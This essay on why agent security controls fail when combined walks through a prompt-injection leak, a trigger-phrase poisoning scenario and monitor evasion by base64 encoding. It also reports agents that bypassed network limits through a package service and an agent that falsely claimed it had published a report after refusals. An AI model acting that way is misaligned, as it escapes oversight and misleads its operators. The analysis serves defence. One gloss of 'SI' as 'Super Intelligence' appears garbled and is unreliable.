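# Combining identity, audit, integrity and monitoring controls into one testable guarantee for AI systems

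## Five kinds of control and what each one promises

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, and they apply security controls to the agents. A control is a mechanism that prevents, detects or records unwanted events. The common ones are identity checks, authorisation, audit logging, integrity checks and monitoring. Large companies already had most of these for employees and servers.

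Each control offers a local guarantee, which is what it ensures if its own assumptions hold. The owner of a system usually wants a system property instead, a statement about how the whole system behaves, including its effects on the outside world. The owner tries to achieve this through composition, which means combining the controls so that they run as one system. But the system property can fail even when every local guarantee holds.

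A small example is enough to see it. A software company uses a coding agent that reads a repository, the folder of files from which the company builds its product. One configuration file in the repository holds a secret key to the customer database. Every Friday the agent writes a status report and posts it to a project-tracking service, which another firm runs and which the company has approved for the purpose. (The model runs on the company's own machines. With a hosted model, the key would leave the company as soon as the agent read it.)

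The owner wants a property with two parts, secrecy and traceability. Secrecy means that nothing leaving the company's systems reveals the key. Traceability means that the company can establish which person authorised the delivery of each report that reaches the tracking service.

### How an agent comes to act

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents by a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and starts again. The software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. In a tool call, for example, the model writes out the name of a tool and its inputs, and the harness runs the tool. The inputs to a posting tool might be an address and the text of a report.

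Programmers can list everything an ordinary service might request by reading its code. With an agent they cannot, as Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, point out, because the model picks the tool and composes the inputs at the moment of the call. (Both work for Aurite AI, which builds controls of this kind, and their paper offers a design with reasons for it, not measurements.)

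Prompt injection works because a model receives its owner's instructions and the material it works on in one stream of text. Anyone who can write into that material can plant instructions there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, describes a case close to the example. Instructions hidden in a code file led Anthropic's Claude Code to read keys from a local file and send them out with ping, a command for testing network connections. Ping looks up the address it is given, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly allowed ping to run without approval. A model could also leak the configuration file without an attacker, by accidentally pasting it into a report.

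A policy is the set of rules that determines which actions and information flows the system permits. A trace records one run as a sequence of events. For example, the agent reads the configuration file, reads the list of open bugs, and then posts the report. If the posted report contains the key, that trace alone proves a breach of secrecy. Subtler leaks may show only when someone compares several runs, so strict secrecy is a hyperproperty, which is a property of sets of traces.

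### The controls one by one

*Architecting a secure system*, a set of course notes from MIT PDOS, calls authentication, authorisation and auditing the "gold standard" for sharing a computer safely, because all three words begin with Au, the chemical symbol for gold. The other two controls are integrity checks and monitoring.

An identity check, or authentication, ties a request to a principal, the person, organisation or program on whose authority an action happens. It guarantees that *whenever the check accepts a request as the coding agent's, the sender holds the coding agent's credential*. This assumes that the company issued the credential to the right program and that nobody has copied or lent it. Oswal and Cadeddu describe companies that let an agent work under an employee's login, after which no log can separate the agent's actions from the employee's. *Requirements and Technology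 for Computer Security* defines authentication more ambitiously, as determining who is responsible for a request, which a credential check alone does not establish. The check also does not show whether the request is a good one, because a genuine agent can send a harmful request.

Authorisation comes next, and its guarantee is that *the gate lets a request through only if the policy permits that principal to make it*. The gate relies on the identity check, and it relies on there being no way round. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial from 1975, named this second condition complete mediation: every path to a protected resource passes through a check, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. (Zero Trust designs, which grant no request a pass for coming from inside the network, still depend on it.)

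An authorisation policy may not match the owner's wishes. This is a particular concern with agents because many gates check the route (who may contact which service), while the harm usually lies in the payload (the content of the request). In Oswal and Cadeddu's example, a rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not determine which payments it may make. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) similarly criticises access control by role or token for taking little account of how sensitive the data is, what the request is for, what happened earlier and who will receive the information later. To protect the key, the coding agent's owner would need controls that consider at least the data's sensitivity and who will receive it later.

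The guarantee of audit logging is that *every request passing the logging point leaves a record, and nobody can change or delete that record without leaving evidence*. Oswal and Cadeddu build such a log by giving each record a cryptographic fingerprint of the records before it and signing the result. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the history and sign it again, and that only someone holding an earlier copy would notice. So the guarantee assumes an honest operator or an outside copy. It also assumes that all relevant requests pass the logging point, because the log can be incomplete even if every record in it is genuine.

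A log can record a theft but not prevent it. That is tolerable for some secrets, such as a key, which a company can replace once it learns of the theft. But the company cannot recall customer data that the thief copied in the meantime. Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful about relying on records in place of prevention. They observed that a burglar who forces a filing cabinet leaves a dent, while a clever intruder in a computer can undo both the damage and the record of it.

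An integrity check is meant to guarantee that *at the moment of the check, the agent's software and model match the approved versions*. A machine can supply signed evidence of what it has loaded, which engineers call attestation. The check depends on a sound measuring component and a sound list of approved versions, and its result holds later only if nothing has changed since. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that the other controls cannot replace it because they would still identify, authorise and record an agent if somebody had swapped one of its software libraries the day before. An integrity check does not show how the approved agent will behave when it reads something hostile, since prompt injection can work without altering any of the agent's files.

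Finally, monitoring guarantees that *every event which reaches the monitor and matches one of its rules raises an alert*. An alert helps only if the relevant events reach the monitor and somebody responds in time. Reid and colleagues consider it a risk in itself that agents act faster and in greater volume than human reviewers can follow. The guarantee does not cover harmful events that match no rule, and an attacker can deliberately produce such events. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that detectors for instructions hidden in data have not remained effective against attackers who adapt to them. Filters for outgoing secrets face the same kind of attacker, though this evidence concerns only injected text.

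| Control | Local guarantee | Main assumptions | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The sender of an accepted request holds the agent's credential | Right program received the credential; nobody copied or lent it | Whether the request is harmful |
| Authorisation | Only requests that the policy permits get through | Identity is correct; no path avoids the gate | Whether the policy fits the owner's wishes |
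| Audit logging | Every request at the logging point leaves a record that nobody can alter unnoticed | All relevant requests pass that point; honest operator or outside copy | Whether the action should have happened |
| Integrity | Software and model match the approved versions when checked | Sound measurement and approved list; no later change | What the approved agent does with hostile input |
| Monitoring | Every received event that matches a rule raises an alert | Relevant events arrive; somebody responds in time | Harmful events that match no rule |

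### The reference monitor

Much in the table depends on a gate that nobody can avoid or tamper with. The classic account of such a gate is Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel worried less about outsiders than about a malicious user with legitimate access. Its remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

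- The mechanism must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Without the last requirement, nobody could establish that the other two hold. Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the day, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the program called on the operating system for input and output. Most of GCOS III ran with the confinement suspended, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS III itself was counted as the monitor, it was far too big to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

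A reference monitor belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. The US standards institute NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, includes hardware and firmware as well as software. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor inside the trusted computing base and the model outside it, so that security does not depend on the model behaving well. The model takes the place of Anderson's malicious user. Complete mediation is harder than it was in 1972 because an agent may act through a command line, a web service or a graphical interface, and one rule has to hold across all of them.

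Even a perfect reference monitor enforces only the policy it has. Anderson deliberately excluded user authentication and the protection of premises and communication lines from the concept, which assumes that they are already in place. The preface to his report warns against applying its plan piecemeal. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a reason for such warnings when they described security as a negative requirement, that no unauthorised use occurs at all, which one could prove only by anticipating every threat. They thought that close attention to single mechanisms, especially unbeatable ones, could produce "false confidence in the system as a whole".

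### A Friday on which every control works

Suppose an outside contributor adds a page of build notes to the repository. In one line, the contributor asks any AI tool preparing a report to append the "build code", defined as the configuration file in base64, a standard encoding that makes text look like random letters. On Friday the agent reads the repository, follows the instruction as if it were part of the task, and posts a report with the encoded key at the bottom.

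The agent itself sent the request, using its own credential. It only read the repository and posted to the tracking service, and the policy permits both. The log contains an unaltered record of both actions. The agent's software and model match the approved versions, since the contributor changed only a page of notes. The monitor has rules for unknown destinations and for text in the format of the company's keys, but it raised no alert because the destination was known and the encoded key no longer has that format. All five local guarantees hold for this trace, even though the key is now on another firm's server.

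G1 to G5 are the five guarantees, and P is the owner's property. The run shows that G1 to G5 can all hold while P fails. P concerns only the meaning of what the agent posts and the person who wanted it posted, and none of the five guarantees refers to either, so the run is not a freak case.

In April 2026, SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reported a very similar case. Security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University got coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub to leak credentials through GitHub itself, the platform where the agents were working. All three companies confirmed the findings.

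The owner's policy was bad, but a better one is not easy to write. A rule against posting anything after reading the configuration file would have stopped the leak, but it would also have blocked every honest status report from an agent that reads the whole repository. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out more generally that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people intended, and it lists checking this as an open research problem.

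Traceability fails in the same run. The log shows the agent's account, which a dozen developers share, and the job runs on a schedule, so nothing in the record leads to a person. Even if the record identified the developer who set up the schedule, the company would still have to decide what she authorised. She had authorised a status report, not the delivery of a key. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to bind an agent's actions back to human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. NIST has since published a summary of the replies, but the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI, for "Super Intelligence", now replaces AI), still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments".

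## Identity, authorisation and Zero Trust: an approved request can still do harm

If the company gave every developer a separate agent account, it could trace each of the coding agent's actions to a named person. The key would still have leaked on Friday, because the outside contributor didn't need an account, only a program that already had one and would act on a line in a page of notes. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

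### The compiler and the billing file

The term dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

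Hardy explained why having the compiler check file names would not solve the problem. Banning output to other directories would stop customers from putting it where they want. Banning output to the compiler's own directory would block people with legitimate access to it, and banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written but became wrong when the staff added the licence. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

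Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used the customer's authority to write the debugging output and its own to write the statistics, but it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to use that file. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

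### The agent as deputy

On Friday the contributor was in the customer's position and the coding agent was in the compiler's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this pattern in agents: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The agent's case is worse because it can take any text it reads as a request, whereas the compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names.

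Capabilities would not have protected the key either. The agent needs one capability for the repository and another for the tracking service to write an honest report, so it would have held both. Hardy's remedy limits which files a program may write to, but not what it writes in them.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy. Let R be the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user, and (agent, resource) is in R but (user, resource) is not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is not allowed to open the personnel database, but the agent is, and it answers.

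Making the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own fixes the salary case but not the Friday case. The developers behind the scheduled job are allowed to read the configuration file, so the pair (developer, configuration file) is in R and the formal condition does not hold. The contributor is the one who lacks permission, but they never logged in and do not appear in the formula.

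An agent can also be the party that lacks authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, bypassed network restrictions through a shared service for fetching software packages. The agents could not reach the open internet themselves, but the package service could, and it acted as the deputy by making requests for them.

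### What better credentials repair

Much of the work on agent identity aims at better credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and concluded that no type of credential is sufficient alone. A static key for a web service works for whoever holds it. A workload identity proves which program is running, but not for whom. A token that also requires proof of a private key is hard for a thief to reuse, but it does not show that the model chose the tool for an authorised purpose. OAuth, a common standard that lets one program act for a user on another service, comes closer because the user grants named permissions. But a permission such as "send email" does not specify the recipient, the content or the task.

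Authorisation gets harder when agents pass work to other agents. A main agent may give a helper only part of the task description, and the helper may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person who made the request. To prevent this, designers narrow the authority at each handover, which the literature calls attenuation. For example, a helper that only summarises documents should not inherit the right to change them. Some credentials let their holder add restrictions before passing them on, such as a deadline, a task number or a permitted recipient. A system can also issue credentials just in time, when an action requires one, so that no agent keeps broad permissions.

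These measures are worth having because they make stolen credentials less useful and can carry the record of who authorised what across several agents. But Friday's agent could still have carried out the injected instruction with a credential that expired after ten minutes, named the responsible developer, and covered only this repository and this project on the tracking service. A narrower credential would have helped only if it excluded the configuration file. The company should exclude that file if the agent can do its work without it, but coding agents often need configuration files to run the software they are changing.

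Another obstacle, which Surapani and colleagues regard as unsolved, is that people delegate goals in ordinary language. Someone who writes "triage these tickets" has not listed the permitted operations, recipients and time limits, and a server can enforce only what somebody has listed. Newer extensions to OAuth can carry such details, but a person or program still has to work them out.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. ("Capability" here means only that a tool is available to the agent, and has little to do with Hardy's capabilities.) All three let a developer choose which tools the agent gets, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before the tool runs. In a demonstration with a simulated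 shop, the model's output was scripted to include a call redirecting payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it.

Mellafe Zuvic then put a gate in front of the tools. It refuses any call whose account is not on the operator's list, and it also checks the tool, the amount and protection against repeated requests. The gate refused the payout, all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal. These were small tests run by the gate's own designer. It worked in these tests because an operator can list the correct payout accounts in advance, somewhere the model cannot reach. The same method would not work for next Friday's status report, because nobody can specify its correct text in advance.

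### Zero Trust and the fresh decision

Companies that worry about these problems often turn to Zero Trust. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture*, NIST Special Publication 800-207 (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020). Zero Trust designs assume that an attacker is already inside the network. Older networks had a guarded edge, and anyone who got past it could move around inside with little resistance. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's 2026 concept paper on agent identity lists SP 800-207 among the guidance that could inform its project.

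The design separates deciding from enforcing. When the coding agent requests access to the repository, the request arrives at a policy enforcement point, a gate on the path to the resource. The gate forwards the request to a policy decision point, which has two parts. The policy engine evaluates the agent's identity, the state of its machine, the rules for this repository and any current warnings, and grants or denies access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by signalling the gate to open a connection, and can later signal it to close the connection.

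Rose and colleagues define Zero Trust by "per-request access decisions", but they also state as a basic tenet that access is granted per session, and they accept a check of the requester made "sometime recently". This difference could matter a good deal for an agent, which may read a hostile page in the middle of a session.

But even the strict version would have let the key leak. The policy permitted both the reading and the posting, and the contributor's notes did not change that. A fresh decision helps when something the engine checks has changed. Here the purpose of the request changed, and the engine had no information about that.

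In 2020, well before companies gave language models tools, Rose and colleagues wrote that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. They also warned that an attacker might trick software that helps run a network's defences into performing a task the attacker has no right to perform.

### The defenders' reply

A defender of Zero Trust has two good answers. The first is that it limits damage. An intruder who takes over one account cannot use it to reach resources outside that account's permissions, so a hijacked coding agent could not have opened the payroll system. This limit keeps many attacks from becoming disasters, but it does not prevent harm done entirely within the account's permissions, as happened on Friday.

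The second answer is that Zero Trust can take behaviour into account. Special Publication 800-207 allows policies to consider past behaviour and departures from it, so the criticism that Zero Trust checks only identity is unfair to the publication, though it may apply to actual deployments. Rose and colleagues contrast an engine that evaluates each request alone with a "contextual" one that also considers recent requests. If a personnel officer usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day, the contextual engine can raise an alert when the number passes 100.

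For an agent, though, past behaviour is a poor guide to what it should do now. The coding agent reads the repository and posts a report every Friday, and it did the same on the Friday of the incident. Behavioural monitoring would need a statement of what the current task permits, access to the agent's actions (including the content it sends), and enough speed to stop an action before it does harm.

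Li, Niu and colleagues built AEGIS, a system along these lines for the shared supercomputers that scientists use (*Attestation is All You Need*, 2026). It is designed to catch a "hijacked authorized agent", which passes every identity and permission check because its credentials are genuine. Each job gets a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. Software on each machine records what the agent does and sends signed evidence every second to a central verifier, which can slow, suspend or end the job. They call this behavioural attestation because the evidence covers the agent's actions, not its software. The verifier also compares agents with one another, since one agent may leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.

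AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack tested, in all three trials of each, after about half a second. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, which is encouraging but a small sample. Before detection, the attacks had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a negligible part of a large genomics data set, but a database key can easily fit into 50 bytes, so detection after half a second would be too late for the coding agent's owner.

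Defining the profile is a bigger difficulty than speed, however. A natural profile for the Friday job would permit reading the repository and contacting the tracking service, so the run would probably have raised no alarm. Li and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. One of their options is to have a language model infer the profile from a task description, with human review where the stakes are high. Mellafe Zuvic would rule that out, on the grounds that no part of a policy should come from a model's output at any stage. I find no easy way to resolve this disagreement in either work. Agents get new tasks too often for people to write every profile by hand, but a model that writes profiles is another component that has to be trusted.

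### A guard, a sandbox and a mediator

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the Friday run. Its agent, a locally run Gemma model with five tools, does small jobs in a repository, some of which end with an upload to an approved service. The repository contains a made-up secret, which the agent may read. The attacker can plant text in material the agent reads, but cannot tamper with the model or the controls.

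The three controls are a guard, a sandbox and a mediator. The guard inspects each tool call the model proposes. It has access to both the destination and the body of a request, but its rule checks only the destination. The sandbox runs the tools with no network connection and makes protected files read-only. Since having no network connection also blocks legitimate uploads, the mediator sends the requests that the guard has approved from outside the sandbox.

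Singh and Srinivasa compared five set-ups, running every task twice in each. The pilot had seven attack tasks and four harmless ones, for a total of 110 runs. A larger study had 18 and 12, for a total of 300. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the unapproved server, or if a protected file changed. They took the results from the servers' receipts and the saved files rather than the controls' own logs.

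| Set-up | Harmful attack runs (pilot) | Harmless tasks completed (pilot) | Harmful attack runs (larger study) | Harmless tasks completed (larger study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard only | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox only | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| Same, with a payload check | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

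The sandbox alone prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked every upload. The two failures in the pilot were the same upload task run twice. In the larger study, all twelve harmless runs that needed the network failed and the other twelve succeeded. Adding the mediator made every upload work again, but it also let secrets out. All six harmful runs in that set-up were leaks through the approved channel, even though the sandbox had kept its own network closed and the guard had approved only requests to the approved service.

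The payload check refuses any request that contains a complete line from a file marked as sensitive. It stopped both leaks in the pilot. In the larger study it missed two, both on the same task, because the request contained the secret value without the rest of its line. It also missed encoded secrets in a separate study of 72 runs. In that study, Singh and Srinivasa's own leak detector missed three encoded secrets, which they found only by decoding the receipts afterwards. The same study tested a ban on sending anything after reading a sensitive file, the kind of rule that would block the coding agent's honest reports. The ban stopped the leaks but also refused the harmless uploads.

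To test whether the guard was simply too crude, an 80-run follow-up used SafeAgents, a guard with a scanner and a language model as judge, and OpenShell, a ready-made sandbox. Twelve runs ended in judge errors, which left 68 valid. With neither restriction, 10 of 12 attack runs did harm. SafeAgents alone allowed harm in 4 of 8 valid attack runs. OpenShell alone allowed none in 12, but only 2 of 4 harmless runs succeeded. With SafeAgents, OpenShell and a mediator together, all 4 harmless runs succeeded, but 2 of 7 valid attack runs delivered the whole secret file in encoded form.

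The judge's errors apparently came from a limit on the length of its answers, since it gave proper verdicts on the same cases when Singh and Srinivasa replayed them with a higher limit. They left the twelve runs unscored instead of counting them as successful defences. The errors do not explain the two leaks, because those requests never reached the judge.

### Approving what a request carries

Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". They also tried approving the payload itself, using a "publication contract". The first version permitted four exact messages at one address. In a 12-run experiment, it blocked both attacks and both harmless uploads. The harmless messages had the right content, but the agent had written a backslash and the letter n where the contract required a line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent falsely claimed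 that it had published the report.

A second, "normalised" contract treated different ways of writing a line break as equivalent and decoded the encoded part before comparing it with the approved public text. In four new runs, it blocked both attacks and allowed both harmless uploads. So the first contract had failed because of formatting, and checking payloads need not prevent useful work, at least when the permitted message is known in advance.

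None of these numbers would apply to a real company. Each study used one model and tasks the researchers had written, with two repeats and no attacker who adapted to the defences. The researchers used their own mediator and designed the normalised contract after seeing the exact one fail. They calculate that zero harmful runs in 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 8 per cent on the same tasks. But a single run in which an approved request delivers the secret shows that approving the destination is not enough, whatever the rate.

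The contract is harder to apply to the coding agent because it depends on somebody knowing the right answer beforehand, as a list of payout accounts does. The company could turn the status report into a form with bug numbers and a fixed choice of statuses, and a gate could check each field. But managers would lose the paragraph in which the agent explains why the release is late. To keep it, they would need a rule about where its information came from, which information-flow designs aim to provide.

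## Integrity checks and audit logs: what their evidence proves

The company's integrity check passed on the Friday of the leak, and its log was intact. Investigators need to know exactly which facts each result is evidence for.

### From a hash to an attested machine

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest. If a company records the digest of its approved model in January and computes the same digest in June, the file has not changed. But an intruder who can replace both the model and the recorded digest can make the two match.

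A digital signature deals with this by linking the digest to the holder of a private key. Only the holder can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A model usually comes as several files, so the signature format of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, lists the hash of every file and covers the list with one signature. Swapping the settings file, for example, would then invalidate the signature.

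The user still has to know whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a signing tool that uses certificates naming the developer or training job. Each certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log records the signature and the certificate, which helps a company notice if a rogue employee releases a model in its name. IBM's *Signature verification* gives the exact signer that users of its Granite models should check for.

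A signature on a file does not show which model a particular machine is running. Remote attestation addresses that question. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, set out its architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The architecture includes several roles, of which three matter here. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In the running example, the attester could be the machine that runs the coding agent, the verifier a service run by the company's security team, and the relying party the server that holds the repository. A check would then go as follows:

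1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
2. The machine has already measured its software in layers. Its built-in firmware hashed the program that starts the operating system, that program hashed the operating system, and the operating system hashed the agent's software and model.
3. A protected component signs these hashes together with the nonce. The agent's software cannot read the signing key.
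4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the hashes with its list of approved values, and issues a signed result.
5. The repository server reads the result and decides whether to release the files.

All of this depends on the protected component. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) forged such evidence on Intel's TDX platform with a small device attached to the server's memory, so the check also assumes that attackers have no physical access to the hardware.

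### Unaltered, loaded and acceptable

The owner of the coding agent might want to make three separate claims:

- The model file is unaltered since its publisher signed it.
- This machine loaded that file.
- The system behaves acceptably.

A valid signature supports the first claim, and attestation supports the second. Poisoned training data shows why the third does not follow. Suppose an attacker publishes many pages of code and reports on the web, knowing that a developer will collect them to train a coding model. In these pages, a harmless-looking phrase always comes before a report that ends with the contents of a configuration file. The model learns this association, and the developer hashes and signs the finished weights without noticing. The company downloads the weights, the signature is valid, and attestation confirms that its machine has loaded exactly those weights, but the agent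 still posts the key when the phrase appears in the repository.

All the evidence in this story is correct. The weights already contained the harmful behaviour when the developer signed them, and the signature ensured that they reached the company unchanged.

The company could not have found the problem by reading the file. Google (2025) describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights" and argues for signing them because users cannot see tampering for themselves. Users cannot see poisoning either, and Google (2023) acknowledged that a signature does not answer every question about a model. Sigstore hopes to extend signing to datasets, which would help investigators trace what went into a model. However, a signed dataset could still contain the attacker's pages if they were added before it was signed.

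The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes hardware-protected computing, accepts that an agent can run exactly the right code and still go wrong because of what it reads, as happened on Friday.

If an agent keeps learning after deployment, a digest of its weights is out of date after the first update. In *Governed Individuation*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compute a start-up digest of the agent's mandate, its prohibitions and the upper limit of its authority, and exclude its weights, memory and learned skills. A matching digest proves which rules are in force, but keeping the agent within them depends on a separate gate that checks its actions.

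### When the state changes after the check

Even the claim that a machine loaded the right software holds only for the moment of the check. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, so designers can shorten the gap between checking the machine and relying on the result, but they can't remove it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

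The nonce proves that the machine signed the evidence after receiving the nonce, but the measurements inside may be much older. Suppose the machine hashes the agent's program at startup, at 8:00. At 8:30, an intruder changes the running program in memory. At 9:00, the verifier sends a nonce, and the machine signs it together with the 8:00 hash. The signature is fresh and the hash is on the approved list, even though the running program has changed.

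The company can shorten the gap by measuring more often, as Li and colleagues do by collecting signed evidence every second. It can protect files better by making the system load the same bytes it has just hashed and refuse later changes, but this does not protect a program already in memory. The relying party can also reject evidence above a certain age, but a strict limit requires more checks, which use scarce power on small devices.

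Problems can also arise before the check runs. Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* modelled Intel TDX mathematically, including the phase in which the platform sets itself up, and found that the claimed integrity, freshness and secrecy properties failed. Earlier work could not have found these failures because it modelled only the attestation protocol.

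### Valid evidence from the wrong machine

Suppose the company now moves the model to a rented server with a trusted execution environment, a protected area that shields a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages, gives the harness an encrypted connection to a server, and attestation gives it evidence that a server runs the approved software. The harness should check both before it sends any source code. Engineers call the combination attested TLS.

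The harness needs both facts to be about the same server. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) describes a relay attack, in which an attacker's machine is at the other end of the connection and presents evidence from a genuine machine elsewhere as its own. (RATS is the IETF's name for its work on remote attestation.) The connection is properly encrypted and the evidence properly signed, but the attacker receives the source code.

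Designers have known about this danger for years. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which put attestation evidence into TLS certificates, discussed how to bind the evidence to the channel. RFC 9334 also requires a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes. Even so, two formal analyses published in 2026 found the link missing or too weak in protocols that companies were using or proposing.

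*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines designs in which the server sends attestation evidence instead of the ordinary certificate. Without the certificate, which identifies the server, the client learns that some protected machine runs the right software, but not whose machine it is. An attacker could redirect the connection to any server that runs the same software, and one compromised machine anywhere could endanger all such connections.

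The second analysis, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), covers relay attacks on protocols that deliver the evidence during the handshake, the opening exchange where the two ends agree on their keys. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exists in the model, to model seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection. TLS derives its keys in stages, so they tested whether the evidence was linked to each stage: the secret that the two ends first share, the key that protects the rest of the handshake, and the key that encrypts the actual data.

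| What the evidence contains | Linked to shared secret | Linked to handshake key | Linked to data key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonce from the client, the server's public key, or both | No | No | No |
| An "early exporter" (a value TLS derives before the handshake ends), alone or with the above | Yes | No | No |
| The researchers' own proposal | Yes | Yes | No |

The company needs the property in the last column, because the data key protects the source code. No design provided it, and Sardar and colleagues suspect that attestation inside the handshake cannot provide it without extra assumptions. Their list of vulnerable systems includes one for private AI processing at Meta and products from Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys. The flaw has a rating of 7.5 out of 10 in the public vulnerability database.

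*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits thoroughly reviewed Meta's system but missed the relay attacks. The reviewers did not use formal methods.

Sardar is also an author of a competing design, which is a reason for some caution. But Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys all published security advisories, and Privasys changed its design in September 2026. The size of the risk is less settled. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that if the evidence includes the server's certificate, a relay attack works only after a private key has leaked, which under its assumptions requires physical access to the machine. Sardar and colleagues maintain that the attacks need no physical access. The risk therefore depends largely on how well a server protects its keys from ordinary software flaws.

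Sardar recommends fixing this by attesting after the handshake. The client and server first agree on their keys, and each derives the same value from them. The server then signs its measurements together with that value and a fresh nonce, and the client compares the value with its own. Evidence from another machine would contain a value from a different session, so the client would reject it. As of April 2026, Sardar knew of no attack on this method, though the formal proof was unfinished. An IETF working group now has the task of standardising attested TLS. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, requires evidence to be bound to the connection and calls for formal analysis while the standard is being written.

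Another repair works with existing TLS software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) ties the evidence to Y, the public number that the server contributes to the key agreement. The evidence contains the digest

b = H(server role, group, Y),

where "group" names the kind of arithmetic the two ends have agreed to use. The client computes b from the Y that it received itself. Anyone can see Y, so the design relies on the approved operating system and TLS software to keep the matching secret number inside the protected machine.

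### A log with four entries

Hashes can also protect a sequence of records. Suppose that the log for Friday has four entries:

- e1: the agent reads the configuration file.
- e2: the agent reads the list of open bugs.
- e3: the gate approves a post to the tracking service.
- e4: the agent posts the report.

In a hash chain, each new digest covers the new entry and the digest before it:

h1 = H(e1), h2 = H(h1, e2), h3 = H(h2, e3), h4 = H(h3, e4).

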